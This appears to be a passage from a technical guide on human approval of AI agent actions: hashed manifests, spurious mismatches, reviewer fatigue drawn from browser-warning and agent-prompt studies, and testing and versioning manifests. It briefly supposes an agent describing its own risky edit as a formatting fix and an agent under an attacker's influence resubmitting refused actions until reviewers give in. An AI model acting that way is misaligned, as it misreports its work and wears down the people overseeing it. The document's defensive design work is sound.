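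Li and colleagues again used their own definition of a boundary, so a crossing isn't necessarily harmful. Catching every crossing would also have meant stopping about one call in five, which could still be a lot of interruptions. For these sessions, they report how many crossings ConLeash caught, but not how often it asked unnecessarily.

Sixteen people then tried both ConLeash and an ordinary interface with tool-wide approvals. They chose "always allow" for 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary interface, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls run under earlier approvals. People seem more willing to give a permanent approval when they can see its limits. But the group was small, a member of the research team moderated every session, and the tasks in this comparison replayed recorded calls. The results also don't show whether participants refused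 harmful calls when ConLeash prompted them.

The language model in ConLeash takes about 4.7 seconds to classify a call, so classifying the 40 template edits would take about three minutes in total unless the system reused earlier classifications. ConLeash's approvals also can't include time limits such as "allow for today", so the executor would have to enforce the templates' end date separately.

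### When people leave the decision for later

Standing approvals save prompts only if reviewers are willing to decide in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this by having 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action, and another reviewed only those a model passed on. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

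| Method | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Review by a model first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules reduced prompts, but more unrequested actions went through, few of them automatically. Of the 148 that ran in the third group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. This group approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions it was asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked about every action.

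The reason isn't clear. Participants with rules saw only the actions that their rules hadn't settled, and Yan assigned later recruits only to that group. The rules also covered broad categories rather than a specific directory or amount. "Spend money" included both an airport ride that the task required and a lounge pass that nobody had requested, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have been right for both. A narrower limit might have separated them, but Yan didn't test one.

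The 35 participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of them chose it for all four categories. Including the time they spent setting the rules, the group took about as long as the people who approved every action.

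## How needless mismatches change what reviewers do

In Yan's study, most people who set rules chose to be asked for approval, so the safety of their agents depends on how they answer. Spurious mismatches make it harder to answer well, because they add requests that should almost always be approved.

Suppose a manifest has twenty fields, and each has a 1% chance of changing harmlessly before a run, independently of the others. The chance that at least one has changed is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Suppose also that a consequential change happens before one run in 1,000 and that the manifest catches it. In 1,000 runs, the executor then refuses about 182 because of harmless changes and one because of the consequential change, so about one mismatch in 183 matters.

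| Fields | Harmless changes in each | Runs refused | Mismatches that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% of runs | 5% | 1 in 50 |
| 20 | 1% of runs | 18% | 1 in 183 |
| 40 | 1% of runs | 33% | 1 in 332 |
| 20 | 0.1% of runs | 2% | 1 in 21 |

In the last row, the designer keeps all twenty fields but makes them more stable, for example by normalising them. The table overstates the number of mismatches when fields change together, because a software update that alters five of them at once stops only one run.

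A team that runs 20 such actions a day would see three or four mismatches a day, but a consequential change only about once in 50 working days. At the 23-second median from Hossain and colleagues, 183 reviews take about 71 minutes. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend stopping one bad deployment, provided the reviewer still notices it after approving so many harmless changes.

### When binding more lets more through

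Let u be the share of consequential changes that the manifest leaves unbound and no other check catches. Let a be the chance that a reviewer approves the action again without noticing a consequential change that did cause a mismatch. The share of consequential changes that get through is then:

u + (1 − u)a

The first term covers the changes that never reach the reviewer, and the second covers those that the reviewer waves through.

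Suppose, for illustration, that a narrow manifest has u = 10% and a = 20%. The share that gets through is 10% + 90% × 20%, or 28%. A wider manifest reduces u to 2%, but its extra mismatches raise a to 60%, so the share that gets through rises to 2% + 98% × 60%, or about 61%. The wider manifest protects the company less, even though it catches more changes.

The system stops a share (1 − u)(1 − a) of consequential changes, so widening the manifest reduces that share if 1 − a falls by a larger proportion than 1 − u rises. In the example, 1 − u, the share of consequential changes that cause a mismatch, rises only from 90% to 98%. An increase in a from 20% to about 27% would cancel that gain.

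A manifest that misses a lot has more room for improvement. With u = 50% and a = 20%, 60% of consequential changes get through, about as many as with the wide manifest and its tired reviewer. Adding unstable fields is therefore most likely to backfire when the manifest already covers nearly everything that matters and the designer is trying to catch the rest.

The model also assumes that the reviewer can approve the action again and that inattention spreads from one field to another. The second assumption may be wrong. A reviewer who has learned to ignore changes in the terminal type might still stop at a change of cluster if the request makes the difference obvious. A single value of a can't represent different levels of attention to different fields.

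### Browser warnings

The best field data on needless warnings comes from web browsers. A browser checks a site's certificate to confirm it has reached the real site, and warns the user if the check fails. As with a hash mismatch, the cause may be an attack but is usually something harmless, such as a badly configured server.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how often Chrome and Firefox users clicked through browser warnings to the site. It covered 25.4 million warnings over two months, using data from users who had agreed to share it. Firefox users clicked through about a tenth of malware and phishing warnings. Chrome users clicked through 18.0% of phishing warnings and 23.2% of malware warnings. For certificate warnings, the rates were 33.0% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

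Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, while many certificate warnings were false alarms, so people ignored certificate warnings more often, as the model assumes. But false alarms can't explain why Chrome's click-through rate for certificate warnings was twice Firefox's. Firefox remembered a user's exception for a site by default, whereas Chrome repeated the warning at every visit, which may partly explain the difference. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns away from one faulty site and visits another nine times. The same behavior produces a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

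Chrome's certificate warnings also differed by type of error:

| Error | Share of warnings | Clicked through | Time to click through about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Wrong site name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired certificate | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

Users clicked through the most common error most often and fastest, which Akhawe and Felt consider a sign of warning fatigue. With only three types of error, other explanations are possible. For example, they suggest that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site used to work, while a site with an untrusted issuer has always produced the warning. A hash mismatch also follows something that worked, so reviewers might start out more alert to it than we would expect from these rates.

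Clicking through a warning doesn't prove carelessness either. The user may have ignored the warning, or may have known the site and judged correctly that nothing was wrong. In 21.3% of cases where Firefox users opened the dialog for adding an exception, they unticked the box that would make the exception permanent, so at least some were thinking about the decision.

*Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) investigated the causes of false certificate warnings. The researchers collected 361 million reports from Chrome users over a year and wrote rules that identified a cause for 62.8% of them. About half of these came from faults on the server, and the rest from the user's own device or network. A wrong clock accounted for 33.5% of the reports from Windows, and certificates that the server had failed to send accounted for 35.8% of those from Android. Since one fault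 can cause about a third of the warnings on a platform, it is worth looking for the cause before redesigning the prompt. The study didn't measure attention, so it can't show that false alarms make people careless.

### What repetition does to attention

Field data like this can't separate the effect of repeated warnings from differences between sites and users. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed the same people over time in two experiments. In the first, participants looked at 260 warnings a day for five days while researchers scanned their brains and tracked their eyes. Their attention fell over the week and only partly recovered overnight.

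The second experiment measured students' behavior in an app store that the team built. The team asked them to install and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The instructions told students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting photos, and a quiz checked that they knew which four. The 102 students saw 7,248 lists, or about 4.7 each per weekday, which is close to the number of mismatches in the twenty-field example.

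At the start, students rejected 87% of the apps they should have rejected. After three weeks, the rate was 55% for those who always saw the same design and 76% for those who saw a design whose colours, symbols or animation kept changing.

For the unchanging design, a rose from 13% to 45%. A rise that large would cancel the benefit of widening a manifest to cover all consequential changes instead of 63% of them. But some students may have concluded that the rule didn't matter, because those who installed forbidden apps came to no harm. That doesn't easily explain why the changing design worked better, which suggests that attention was also involved.

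More than a third of the lists in Vance and colleagues' experiment contained a forbidden permission, so the warnings were often justified, yet attention still declined. The decline might be worse if only one warning in 183 were justified, but the experiment can't show by how much because it didn't vary the number of false alarms.

*Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) reports the closest experiment to a hash mismatch. Participants responded to the same dialog repeatedly, some groups more times than others, before the text in one field changed. With the plain version of the dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change by about two-thirds. If reviewers' attention fell that much, a wider manifest would have to catch more than three times as many consequential changes to be worth having.

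Two other versions made people interact with the field that contained the change, and with these, more repetition didn't reduce the share who responded. Versions that delayed when people could dismiss the dialog also helped, but some became less effective with repetition. The task was artificial and nothing was at stake, so the threefold drop may not carry over to someone responsible for a production system.

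However, fewer prompts don't guarantee better answers. In Yan's study, the group with standing rules had fewer prompts to answer but still let more unrequested actions through, although it wasn't asked about the same actions.

The evidence that repetition weakens attention is good, because it includes experiments that controlled exposure or tracked it over time. The evidence that false alarms do additional damage is weaker and comes mainly from comparisons between different kinds of warning. This difference hardly matters for an approval system, because every spurious mismatch also exposes the reviewer to the warning again.

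### How often people approve agents' actions

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company's earlier figure, from March, was 93%, according to Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026). The increase may reflect different users or commands, so it isn't evidence that people have become less careful.

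A 97% approval rate doesn't show how carefully people decide. If 3% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would one who refused 3% at random and let through almost every harmful request. Anthropic says review can become a habit, but also that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which requests are harmful. Hyrax, a technology blog, describes a test of this kind that Anthropic ran. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the model behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed level.

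The fall from 17% to 5% fits the assumption that a rises with the number of prompts. But the testers let through about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start, when fatigue can't have been the main reason. They may not have understood the commands, or may have felt safe in a test. In one laboratory study of browser warnings that Akhawe and Felt review, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through. Anthropic also used its results to justify making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

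Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through single prompts by reflex. That may be true, but people also reject plans because they have changed their minds or want a different approach, and a request to list the files in a folder gives them less to disagree with.

Hossain and colleagues' experiment shows that poor information can lead to unsafe approvals even in a session of 12 decisions. Volunteers who saw only the short description answered 57.1% of questions about the requests correctly, compared with 81.7% for the group with the fullest explanation. Volunteers also found the fuller screens more demanding, with workload scores of about 43 or 44 out of 100 instead of 27. A system that showed everything at every mismatch would therefore also use up reviewers' attention. Hossain and colleagues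 expect habituation to become the main risk when harmful requests are rare, but their study couldn't test this.

None of these studies measured what reviewers do after a hash mismatch. A direct test would assign reviewers at random to see few or many spurious mismatches, then show everyone the same consequential change. Without such data for a particular system, its designer can only estimate *a*. The direction of the effect is fairly certain, though, and a small rise in *a* is enough to eliminate the advantage of a nearly complete manifest.

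### Resolving a mismatch without the reviewer

After a refusal, the executor should check what changed before deciding whether to request another approval. To do this, it needs to keep the approved manifest as well as its hash and compare the fields.

Chrome's developers handled several causes of false warnings without asking users to decide anything. On Android, when a server failed to send a certificate the browser needed, Chrome began fetching it and repeating the full check. Missing certificates' share of certificate errors on Android fell from about 36% to 3.0% by August 2017. The repair doesn't help an attacker, because the site still has to pass the same check. Similarly, when a lookup fails, an executor can repeat it, rebuild the manifest and run the action only if the hash now matches the approved one.

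Looking up a different name is riskier than repeating the same lookup. When a certificate didn't match a site's address, Chrome tried the address with or without the `www` prefix and took the user there if it worked. Acer and colleagues started with this case because different people can control other parts of the same site. Similarly, an executor can look up a server's new network address if the server can still prove the identity in the manifest, but it shouldn't substitute a server with a similar name.

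Some faults require a person to fix something rather than approve it. When Chrome recognised that the computer's clock was wrong, it replaced the usual warning with a page that said so and offered no way to continue. In 53% of the reports from that page, the user corrected the clock before leaving, compared with 3.9% when Chrome showed its general warning for the same problem. The difference is partly because users who saw the clock page had to fix the clock to reach the site. Similarly, if a required setting is missing, an executor should name it and wait for someone to supply it, because approving the action again wouldn't help.

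An automatic diagnosis can be wrong. Chrome tried to detect the login pages that hotels and airports put in front of their networks, and 34 of a sample of 100 detections were wrong. An attacker may also try to disguise an attack as an ordinary fault. An executor shouldn't label a mismatch "probably harmless" unless it has checked the cause, and it shouldn't skip the hash check even when the label is correct.

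Acer and colleagues expected their four changes to remove about a quarter of Chrome's certificate warnings, so most would remain. The billing deployment has fewer possible causes, and the company can decide in advance how to handle each:

| What the executor finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The cluster doesn't answer when asked for its identifier | tries again a few times, then stops |
| The agent has requested a different build | asks the reviewer, showing both versions and the changes between them |
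| `deploy.sh` has changed | asks the reviewer, showing the changed lines |
| The cluster has a different identifier | stops, alerts an administrator and requires a new review |
| The executor's settings have changed | asks an administrator who can judge the new settings |
| Version 4.3 is already running | cancels the request and tells the person who wanted the upgrade |

When the script has changed since it was approved, a person should decide whether to run the new version. The company could run a saved copy of the approved script without asking, but that copy would still have any fault the release team revised the script to fix.

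In the last row, a re-approval button would do harm, because the upgrade to version 4.2 would now be a downgrade. Someone who still wants that version should request a rollback, which is a different decision.

### What to show when a person must decide again

A second request that looks exactly like the first gives the reviewer little reason to read it. The useful information is the difference between them:

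```
Deploy billing 4.2 to prod-eu
You approved this at 10:14. One thing has changed since then.

deploy.sh, line 48
  approved:  migrate --check-only
  now:       migrate

Changed by the build agent at 10:31.
Everything else in the manifest is the same.
```

The approved script only checked whether the database could be converted, but the new one converts it. A reviewer can see that in a few seconds from a comparison of the two scripts. Trusted software has to write that comparison, because the agent might describe its own edit as a formatting fix.

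The changed value belongs in the main text of the warning. Chrome put the specific error there, and click-through rates differed by 24.4 percentage points between the most and least ignored errors. Firefox put the error in a second dialog, and users confirmed the exception 80% to 88% of the time for each common error type. Links to further details made almost no difference in either browser. Users opened Chrome's explanation for 1.6% of certificate warnings, and Akhawe and Felt recorded no one opening the technical details in Firefox.

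If several fields have changed, the request should start with those most likely to alter the decision. The full manifest should still be available, because the importance of a change can depend on fields that stayed the same. For example, a new script may be harmless on a test cluster but dangerous on the production one. A different reviewer, or one returning after several days, should see the whole request.

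Small changes can also add up. Suppose a reviewer approves five successive edits to `deploy.sh`, each of which looks minor compared with the previous version. If each request shows only the latest edit, the reviewer never sees their combined effect. The executor can avoid this by also showing the total difference from the last version someone reviewed in full.

Asking "Are you sure?" after the reviewer has decided adds little. About 85% of people who opened Firefox's second dialog went on to confirm. Users bypassed Chrome's malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, so further clicks rarely change the result.

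An approval prompt can require the reviewer to use the changed value rather than just click again. If the cluster has changed, the reviewer might have to choose the new one from a list before the approval button works. In the experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, this kind of interaction remained effective after repeated exposure. It is slow, however, so it suits changes that could do serious damage. Requiring it for every harmless mismatch would mostly annoy people.

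The executor should also limit how often an agent can resubmit a refused action. An agent may retry with small variations, and one under an attacker's influence could do so deliberately until the reviewer gives in. After two or three refusals, the executor can stop accepting the request and alert a person to investigate the cause.

The same problem arises on GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code. A project can turn on a setting that dismisses an existing approval when someone adds commits that change the code under review. The author then needs another approval before merging, and the reviewer can choose to review only the changes since the previous review. Without the setting, the author can add code after the approval and merge it without another review.

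The setting dismisses an approval however minor the change, so correcting a spelling mistake in a comment has the same effect as adding a database command. If authors usually tidy their code after approval, reviewers will get many second reviews with little to check. Asking authors to finish tidying before they request a review prevents these mismatches and keeps the check in place for changes that matter.

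## Testing a manifest's scope and correcting it

A designer can find the fields that cause needless mismatches, and the dependencies the manifest misses, before reviewers have to deal with either. People who maintain software builds already test for both faults, because a build script lists the files that each output depends on. *Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* (2024) calls it a missing dependency when the build uses a file that the script doesn't list, and a redundant dependency when the script lists a file that the build doesn't use. These correspond to under-binding and over-binding, respectively. Spall, Mitchell and Tobin-Hochstadt write in *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies* (2020) that most build scripts have both.

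### Changing one dependency at a time

Licker and Rice, in *Detecting Incorrect Build Rules*, describe a test that works on almost any build. They trace a full build to learn which files each program reads and writes. Then they change one input, rebuild, and compare what the build tool updated with what it should have updated. Starting from roughly 500 open-source projects, they found faults in about 30. In Redis, a database, changes to 87 of the 545 files they tested left something out of date, and changes to 4 caused unnecessary work. In MySQL Server, another database, they tested 21 files; changes to 1 left something out of date, and changes to the other 20 caused unnecessary work.

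The same test for a manifest has four steps:

1. In a test environment, run the action several times with nothing changed, and record its effects.
2. Approve the action, change one dependency, and let the executor decide whether to run it.
3. Turn off the executor's check, run the action with the same change, and record the effects again.
4. Ask someone who knows the action whether any difference could change a reviewer's decision.

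The first step reveals differences that the test didn't cause. For example, the Linux kernel's build regenerates a file containing the current time every minute, which caused false reports in Licker and Rice's results. The third step is necessary because a refused action has no effects to examine.

| | The executor refuses | The executor runs the action |
|---|---|---|
| The change could alter the decision | Correct. Keep the treatment. | Missed change. Bind the dependency, fix it, recheck it or limit it to a range. |
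| The change could not alter the decision | Spurious mismatch. Normalise the value, replace it with a condition or leave it out. | Correct. Keep the treatment. |

Each dependency needs several test values, including a missing one and the worst one an attacker could choose. For example, putting a directory with a fake `tar` at the front of `PATH` would show that the search path matters, whereas adding an empty directory to the end would suggest that it doesn't. Some tests should change a value just after the executor's check, to see whether the action still uses the checked value.

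When Licker and Rice couldn't repair a build, they confirmed the fault by making an edit that should have broken it. The build still succeeded because the tool hadn't recompiled anything. A tester can do something similar with `common.sh`, a second script that `deploy.sh` might load, by making its first line exit with an error. If the deployment starts and then fails, the executor didn't detect the change. Such files are worth testing early because Licker and Rice repeatedly found build rules that named a script but omitted the modules it loaded or the tool that did the work.

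The designer can also test the trials themselves by removing one field from the manifest at a time and repeating them all. If removing a field causes no additional changes to be accepted, either the manifest doesn't need the field or the trials never exercised it. Zhang and colleagues removed checks from EffectMatch, the system they developed, in this way. When they removed the comparison of results, the system accepted all 117 incorrect results in the business tasks, which the full version had rejected.

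### Changing two dependencies together

Suppose `deploy.sh` saves a backup in the temporary directory, but only when it upgrades from version 4.0. Moving that directory to a small disk is harmless while version 4.1 is running, and so is upgrading from 4.0 if the directory hasn't moved. If both change, the disk fills up and the script continues without a usable backup. The executor accepts both changes because `TMPDIR` is outside the hash and version 4.0 is within the permitted range.

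Changing one dependency at a time would never reveal this. A list of k dependencies has k(k − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so twelve dependencies have 66. Only pairs in which both values can change without a refusal need a test, because the executor refuses whenever an exactly bound value changes. In the billing deployment, the values that can change are the terminal type, the temporary directory, the request identifier and the running version within its range, which make only six pairs. After finding the backup problem, the designer has the executor set `TMPDIR` to a directory with enough space.

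NIST, the US standards institute, reports that one or two parameters caused most software failures across a range of applications, and that three or more caused progressively fewer. Kacker and Kuhn note in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* that no reported failure involved more than six. These figures support testing pairs before larger groups, but they describe ordinary faults, and an attacker can look for an unusual combination.

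### Replaying past runs

The designer can use the sandbox to see what happens if a value changes, and records of past runs to see how often it does. For each past run, the designer builds the proposed manifest from the values at approval and again from those at execution, then counts the mismatches by field. Runs in which two fields changed need a separate count, because loosening only one of them wouldn't have prevented the refusal.

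In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) replayed 271,035 recorded decisions from code review, translation and writing assistance to test when an earlier human decision could replace a new one. They varied only the rules for skipping a review. The basic rule reused a decision if a chosen set of inputs, called the key, matched exactly.

| Decisions | What the key contained, besides the policy version | Reviews skipped | Skipped reviews where the person had decided differently, as a share of all decisions |
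|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | repository, results of automated checks, normalised text of the change | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Translations | source text and the two languages | 16.8% | 5.3% |
| Writing suggestions | preceding text and prompt template | 72.0% | 27.6% |

The key for writing suggestions left out the suggestion itself, so two different suggestions could have the same key. About 38% of the reused decisions differed from what the writer had done. People can be inconsistent, so a difference doesn't prove that the key was too narrow. But Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that reuse is safe only if the key contains every input relevant to the decision or another check covers what it omits.

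Their records also show why it helps to log the cause of each result. A second rule, which skipped review for short, low-risk translations, doubled the disagreement to 10.6%. The team could trace the increase to that rule because the log recorded the rule or key behind every decision. In about 63% of the extra reviews the second rule skipped, the person had decided differently.

A replay should start by reproducing known results. Bindschaedler and colleagues recomputed the hashes of all 252,386 items whose content was on record, and every one matched. A designer whose replay can't reproduce old approval hashes should fix that before counting mismatches. A replay can't test values that nobody recorded. None of these records included proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the team had to invent that data to test the credential check.

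### Watching the manifest in use

After release, the system should log every mismatch, including which field changed, its old and new values, who changed it, and what the reviewer decided. The log can store a digest in place of a long value, but it should store only a description of a secret one.

If a field causes many mismatches and reviewers approve nearly all of them again, it may need looser treatment. The approvals alone don't prove this, because needless mismatches also make reviewers more likely to approve bad changes. Someone without a deadline should examine a sample of the approved mismatches. Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly don't let past agreement justify a rule that skips review. Their design requires the rule to state which cases it covers and which faults its checks can't detect. A field that never causes a mismatch adds no work for reviewers, so the lack of mismatches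 is no reason to remove it.

Missed changes don't appear in this log, because the hash matches and the action runs normally. To find them, trusted software has to compare the action's actual effects with the approved ones. After a billing deployment, it can check which build the cluster is running, what changed in the database, and which messages the company's systems sent. A person should investigate anything the approved manifest doesn't explain.

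That comparison can only be as complete as the record of effects. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, an action made an extra change to a database. When they left that change out of the record, the result appeared to match the approval in all 20 runs. Comparing effects also can't detect a faulty approval when the effects are correct. In another of their tests, the results were right but the approvals belonged to different attempts. When they removed the check for this, all 45 runs went through.

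### How much a clean test proves

Suppose n independent trials of consequential changes produce no missed change. If the true missed-change rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 clean trials, the rate could therefore be as high as 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. If one of the 300 trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ 300, or 1.6%.

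Only consequential changes count towards n. At the assumed rate of ten a year for the billing deployment, the company would need 30 years to observe 300, so it has to create most of its evidence in a sandbox. Sandbox trials are rarely independent. For example, twenty different edits to `deploy.sh` all go through the same digest comparison, so if the executor catches the first, it will almost certainly catch the other nineteen.

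The bound also applies only to the kinds of change that the trials represent. Shu's check stopped 4,403 invalid actions in Shu's own test, which would give a bound of about 0.07%, but the check let through a quarter of another team's attacks.

### Dependencies that nobody listed

A designer who forgets a dependency when writing the manifest will probably forget it again when writing the tests. Licker and Rice's method similarly gives no warning when a dependency is missing from both the build script and their trace. Their trace omits environment variables and the clock, and they assume that downloaded files never change.

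Spall and colleagues' build system traces each run and treats whatever the run used as its dependencies, so nobody has to list them. This works for builds because the trace of one run can determine whether the next is necessary. An approval must come before the run, so the designer has only traces of earlier runs, which may have taken a different path.

Existing lists can help. Reproducible Builds, a project that aims to make the same source code always produce identical software, has collected many conditions that unexpectedly alter a build. Its *Adding build variance* includes the date, language settings, number of processor cores, computer and user names, and directory. Its *Variations in the build environment* lists 16 sources of variation, including the file owners, permissions and timestamps that archives store.

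A manual published by Arch Linux describes reprotest, which repeats a build under varied conditions. It can run further builds to find which condition or environment variable changed the output. Its search for variables relies on built-in lists of what to include and exclude, so it can miss some.

A tester can also change many conditions at once by running the action on a new machine, as a different user, on another date and in another language. If the effect differs, the tester restores half of the conditions and tries again. Finding the one responsible condition among 64 takes six rounds this way. If the effect stays the same, that single run is some evidence that none of the conditions matters, although two changes could have cancelled each other out.

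It also helps to have someone else write tests meant to make an approved action do something the reviewer didn't approve. That person may still overlook conditions that exist only in production, which is another reason to compare effects after release.

The tests need repeating when the action changes, because a new version of `deploy.sh` may read something that the old one didn't. This need not take long. *Efficient Build Dependency Verification Using eBPF and Incremental Analysis* describes an incremental way to check build dependencies after each saved change, which reduced the average time across 300 projects from about 21 minutes to 24 seconds.

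### The finished billing deployment

The company tests its manifest with 20 consequential and 20 harmless changes to each dependency. All counts in this example are invented. A dash means no value the agent sets can alter the deployment.

| Dependency | Treatment | Reason | Consequential changes missed | Harmless changes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service and environment | bind as named fields | the reviewer chooses them | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
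| Shell and working directory | bind the full paths | they determine which files the script uses | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Content of `deploy.sh` | bind the digest | the agent can edit it | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Build | bind the digest and install by it | the label can move | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Cluster | bind the name and identifier | the name can lead elsewhere | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Version now running | recheck that it is at least 4.0 and lower than 4.2 | colleagues install small updates | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
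| Policy, approval and expiry | recheck | they can change at any time | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Executor's settings | bind the version number | they include the search path and the account | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| `PATH` and `TMPDIR` | fix | one value suits every run | – | 0 of 20 |
| `TERM` and the request identifier | leave out | they don't affect the deployment | – | 0 of 20 |
| Every other variable | remove | the script doesn't need them | – | 0 of 20 |

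The executor misses none of the 160 consequential changes, so the upper bound on its miss rate is at best about 1.9%. It refuses 40 of the 220 harmless changes, but that fraction doesn't estimate the spurious-mismatch rate, because the company chose how often to make each change. The company expected the refusals over `deploy.sh`, but the refusals over the settings are more serious than they look.

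In the first year, the company attempts 200 approved deployments. Nothing consequential changes in 190 of these, but the executor still refuses 34 of the 190. According to the log, 27 refusals result from changes to the executor's settings, 6 from changes to the script and 1 from both. Administrators edit some setting about twice a week, and approvals wait 14 hours on average, so settings change during many of these waits. Most of the edits concern other tools or the format of logs. An administrator examines the settings changes in all 28 cases and finds that none affects the deployment.

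Each of the other ten deployments follows a consequential change, and the executor stops nine of them. Before the tenth, a colleague had turned on a feature that emails every customer when the billing service restarts. Nobody had listed this feature, and the test cluster didn't have it. The company discovers the emails when it compares the deployment's effects with the approved ones.

The designer makes two changes. A digest of only the settings that this deployment uses replaces the version number of all the settings. A new condition requires the restart emails to be off. The revised manifest is:

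```
{ "format": 2,
  "program": "/bin/bash",
  "script": "/srv/deploy/deploy.sh",
  "script_sha256": "9f1c...",
  "options": { "service": "billing", "env": "prod",
               "image": "billing@sha256:41ab..." },
  "cwd": "/srv/deploy",
  "env": { "DEPLOY_CLUSTER": "prod-eu" },
  "cluster_id": "c-71f0",
  "require": { "running_version": ">=4.0 <4.2",
               "restart_emails": "off" },
  "settings_sha256": "c05d..." }
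```

The settings digest covers the fixed search path, the temporary directory and the name of the deployment account. It leaves out the account's access token. The company then replays the year's deployments with the revised manifest:

| | Original manifest | Revised manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-change rate | 1 of 10 (10%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| Spurious-mismatch rate | 34 of 190 (17.9%) | 9 of 190 (4.7%) |
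| Spurious mismatches from the settings alone | 27 | 2 |
| From the script alone | 6 | 7 |
| From both | 1 | 0 |

The run in which both fields changed still fails, but now only because of the script. The share of refusals that had a good reason rose from 21% (9 of 43) under the original manifest to 53% (10 of 19) under the revised one.

The lower spurious-mismatch rate is fairly convincing, because it rests on 190 runs and has a known cause. The missed-change rate is much less certain. The designer added the email condition after seeing the one failure, so it was bound to succeed in the replay. Even without that problem, ten cases with no missed changes would leave an upper bound of about 26% on the rate. The next year's deployments will be a fairer test of both rates.

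### Changing the manifest's format

The revised manifest has a format number, which the hash covers. Without it, an agent might get the executor to check an action under an older format that lacks the email condition. The number should identify both the list of fields and the rules for normalising values, because a change to either can alter the hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues tie the version of their normalising software to the policy version and never reuse a decision under a different policy version.

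What happens to existing approvals depends on why the format changed:

| Change to the format | What to do with existing approvals |
|---|---|
| Adds a field because the old format missed something important | retire them and ask again |
| Removes a field or loosens its treatment | keep checking them under the old format until they expire |
| Only writes the same values differently | convert them, and record which approval each new record came from |

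The billing company's standing approval for small fixes to version 4.2 doesn't mention restart emails. The company should retire that approval, as OpenClaw did with saved approvals that weren't tied to a directory. Filling in the missing field from the current state would be a mistake, because if the emails were turned on at the time, the company would be approving them without the reviewer's decision.

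A new rule doesn't always have to apply to old approvals. When an administrator changes the default lifetime of OpenClaw's approvals for scheduled jobs, existing approvals keep their original terms, and the administrator can revoke them individually. That is reasonable for a change of preference, but it would be unsafe if the old terms had a known security gap.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' approach to reuse is a useful model for the third kind of change. Each reuse creates a new record that leads back to an original decision, and the new record can't itself be reused. A converted approval can likewise point to the manifest the reviewer saw, so an auditor can compare the two.

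An executor should refuse any format it doesn't recognise. Otherwise, if the company goes back to an older executor after a failed update, that executor might ignore `restart_emails` and run the deployment. Similarly, OpenClaw's Mac app won't run a command if an older component lacks an operation it needs. OpenClaw also warns against restoring an old copy of its policy, because that would bring back earlier permissions. Restoring a backup of the approval records has the same risk, since it may contain approvals that someone has since used or withdrawn.

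Retiring many approvals at once causes a burst of requests, which reviewers may approve without much thought. Unless the old format has a serious fault, the company can change it when few approvals are waiting.

### A checklist for an auditor

1. Pick a recent approval, rebuild its manifest from the original systems and confirm that the hash matches.
2. Find a treatment and a reason for every dependency, including those outside the hash.
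3. Change a fixed value in the agent's session and confirm that the action still receives the constant.
4. Edit a file that the approved script loads and see whether the executor refuses to run.
5. Replace a checked file just before the action starts and see which version runs.
6. Ask who wrote the tests, how many independent consequential changes they covered, and what bound that supports.
7. Count mismatches by field, and examine a sample of those that reviewers approved again.
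8. Find out how the company compares actual effects with approved ones, and which effects it can't observe.
9. Submit an approval in a retired format and another in an unknown one, and confirm that the executor refuses both.
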